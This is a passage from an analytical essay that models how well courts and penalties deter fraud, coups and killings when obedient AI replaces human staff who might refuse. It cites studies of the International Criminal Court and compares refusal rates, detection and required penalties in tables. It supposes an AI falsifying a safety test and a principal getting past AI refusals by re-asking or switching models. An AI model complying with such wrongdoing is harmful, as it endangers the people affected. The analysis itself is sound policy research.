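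The International Criminal Court is a closer test, because a national leader cannot abolish it. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) examined deliberate killings of civilians in countries with recent civil wars. They estimated that governments that had joined the court killed about 53 civilians for every 100 they would otherwise have killed. The court's investigations and arrest warrants also seemed to reduce killings by governments. But the court has no police force, and they found little effect in Sudan and Libya, where it had charged people. They attributed part of the overall effect to pressure from aid donors and human rights groups.

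A government that joins the court may already intend to kill fewer people. Jo and Simmons adjusted for the type of government, ongoing civil war and earlier efforts at peace and justice, but these can miss a change in a leader's intentions. OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* calls their methods shaky and argues that any effect is far smaller. *Deterring Atrocities* (Jo and Simmons, 2017) accepts that it is hard to attribute all the changes to the court.

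*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) covered all countries from 1989 to 2020, except Rwanda in the year of its genocide. Joining the International Criminal Court made no significant difference. Countries under investigation had about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year than the model predicted without an investigation, and trials of a country's nationals were also associated with fewer killings there. Prosecutors tend to open investigations when killing is at its worst, so some of that decline might have happened anyway.

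Dancy found no sign that investigations or trials deterred people worldwide, but killings were lower where courts had imposed more and longer prison sentences, both across regions and worldwide. Dancy's explanation is that a sentence expresses condemnation, which changes what people consider acceptable. If so, sentences would probably have little effect on a leader who has already decided to seize power.

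The threat of a trial can also give leaders a reason to stay in power. Leaders responsible for mass atrocities used to go into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders, but since 1998 they have been about six times less likely to do so, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018). In 1998, countries agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Escriba-Folch and Wright (2011), in *Another Follow-Up to Sikkink*, used Kim and Sikkink's data to ask whether trials in neighboring countries discourage dictators from giving up power. Later evidence suggests that such trials do discourage dictators whose rule is highly personal, but matter less when the ruling elite can expect to keep some influence afterwards.

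The prospect of a trial probably restrains some governments, but how much is uncertain. It is unlikely to make up for the refusals lost when obedient AI helps carry out a coup. Even with good records and a 10% chance of a later trial, the plotters would have to dislike the punishment more than five times as much as they wanted power.

### Changing the assumptions

In the model, each person decides independently. This may overstate the strength of human refusal, because soldiers in one unit hear the same speech and watch one another. The table shows the effect of having them all decide alike, and of three other changes to the model.

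| Who carries out the wrong | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Penalty for fraud | Penalty if success brings immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people who all decide alike | 95% | 47% | 2.0G | 41G |
| 20 people, each replaceable once | 95% | 48% | 2.0G | 41G |
| 2 people and AI that refuses 60% of the time | 36% | 23% | 1.6G | 2.4G |
| The same, with good records | 36% | 90% | 0.40G | 0.62G |

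If all 20 people decide alike, they guard against a coup no better than obedient AI does. Real groups probably fall between deciding alike and deciding independently. If all members decided alike half the time and independently the other half, the penalty needed would be 1.4G for a fraud and 4.1G for a coup.

Replaceable staff are almost as weak a check. If the principal can find one substitute for each person who refuses, the plan fails only when two people in a row refuse the same task. But everyone who refuses also learns about the plan. If people who refused had a 20% chance of exposing it instead of 2%, the penalty needed for fraud would fall from 2.0G to 1.7G. Protecting people who refuse and then speak up is therefore useful even in organizations like WorldCom, where a willing colleague could do the work.

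An AI that refused 60% of unlawful orders would stop as many plans as eighteen people who each refused 5% of the time. The penalty needed for fraud would still be about twice what it was with 20 people, because the AI would not replace them as witnesses. If good records were also kept, the penalty needed would fall below its original level for both fraud and coups.

But a principal may be able to ask again or try another model. If each request had an independent 60% chance of refusal, at least one of three requests would succeed 78% of the time, and the penalty needed for fraud would rise from 1.6G to 3.1G. A refusal rate measured on single requests therefore overstates the protection unless something prevents repeated attempts.

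There is also a limit to what any wrongdoer can lose. Suppose an executive could gain $10 million from a fraud and has at most $15 million to lose, counting the cost of prison as money. With 20 people involved, a penalty of $7.7 million is enough to deter the fraud. With obedient AI, the necessary penalty is $39 million, which is more than the executive can lose. The only remaining option is to improve detection, so that outsiders discover about 59% of such frauds instead of 20%. If the executive had only $9 million to lose, even certain detection would not deter the fraud.

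### Harm that no payment repairs

Some people commit wrongs whatever the penalty, often because they are sure that nobody will catch them. If ten such principals each attempt a wrong, about 3.6 attempts succeed when each plan involves 20 people, and about nine succeed when each involves 2 people and obedient AI.

Courts can undo much of the damage from a fraud. If victims get all their money back whenever a fraud is detected, 1.9 of the ten frauds leave victims with a loss when the staff is 20 people. With obedient AI and good records, more frauds succeed, but only 0.9 leave victims with a loss because investigators discover nearly all of them. Under this assumption, liability protects victims better than the human staff did.

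If each wrong is a killing, 3.6 people die in the first case and nine in the second, and even with better records, those nine still die. A court can imprison the killer and compensate the family, but it cannot repair the harm to the victim. Dancy also cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that no penalty can match the crime of mass killing.

The penalty needed to deter wrongdoing depends on the principal's gain, which may be tiny compared with the harm. Suppose a factory owner could save $1 million by having an AI falsify a safety test, at the risk of killing hundreds of people. With 2 people and obedient AI, a penalty of $3.9 million would deter an owner who calculated correctly. An owner who underestimated the chance of detection might go ahead, and raising the penalty afterwards would not help anyone killed. Refusal is more valuable in such cases because it does not depend on the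 owner's calculation.

If government AI acts too fast for a court to stop it, people can seek remedies only after the fact, and the Lawfare scholars warn that these "may be completely inadequate".

Adding a few human approvers would help only slightly. At a refusal rate of 5%, requiring two more people to approve each of the ten killings would reduce expected deaths from nine to about eight. An AI that refused 60% of the orders, and that the principal could not replace or ask again, would reduce expected deaths to 3.6.
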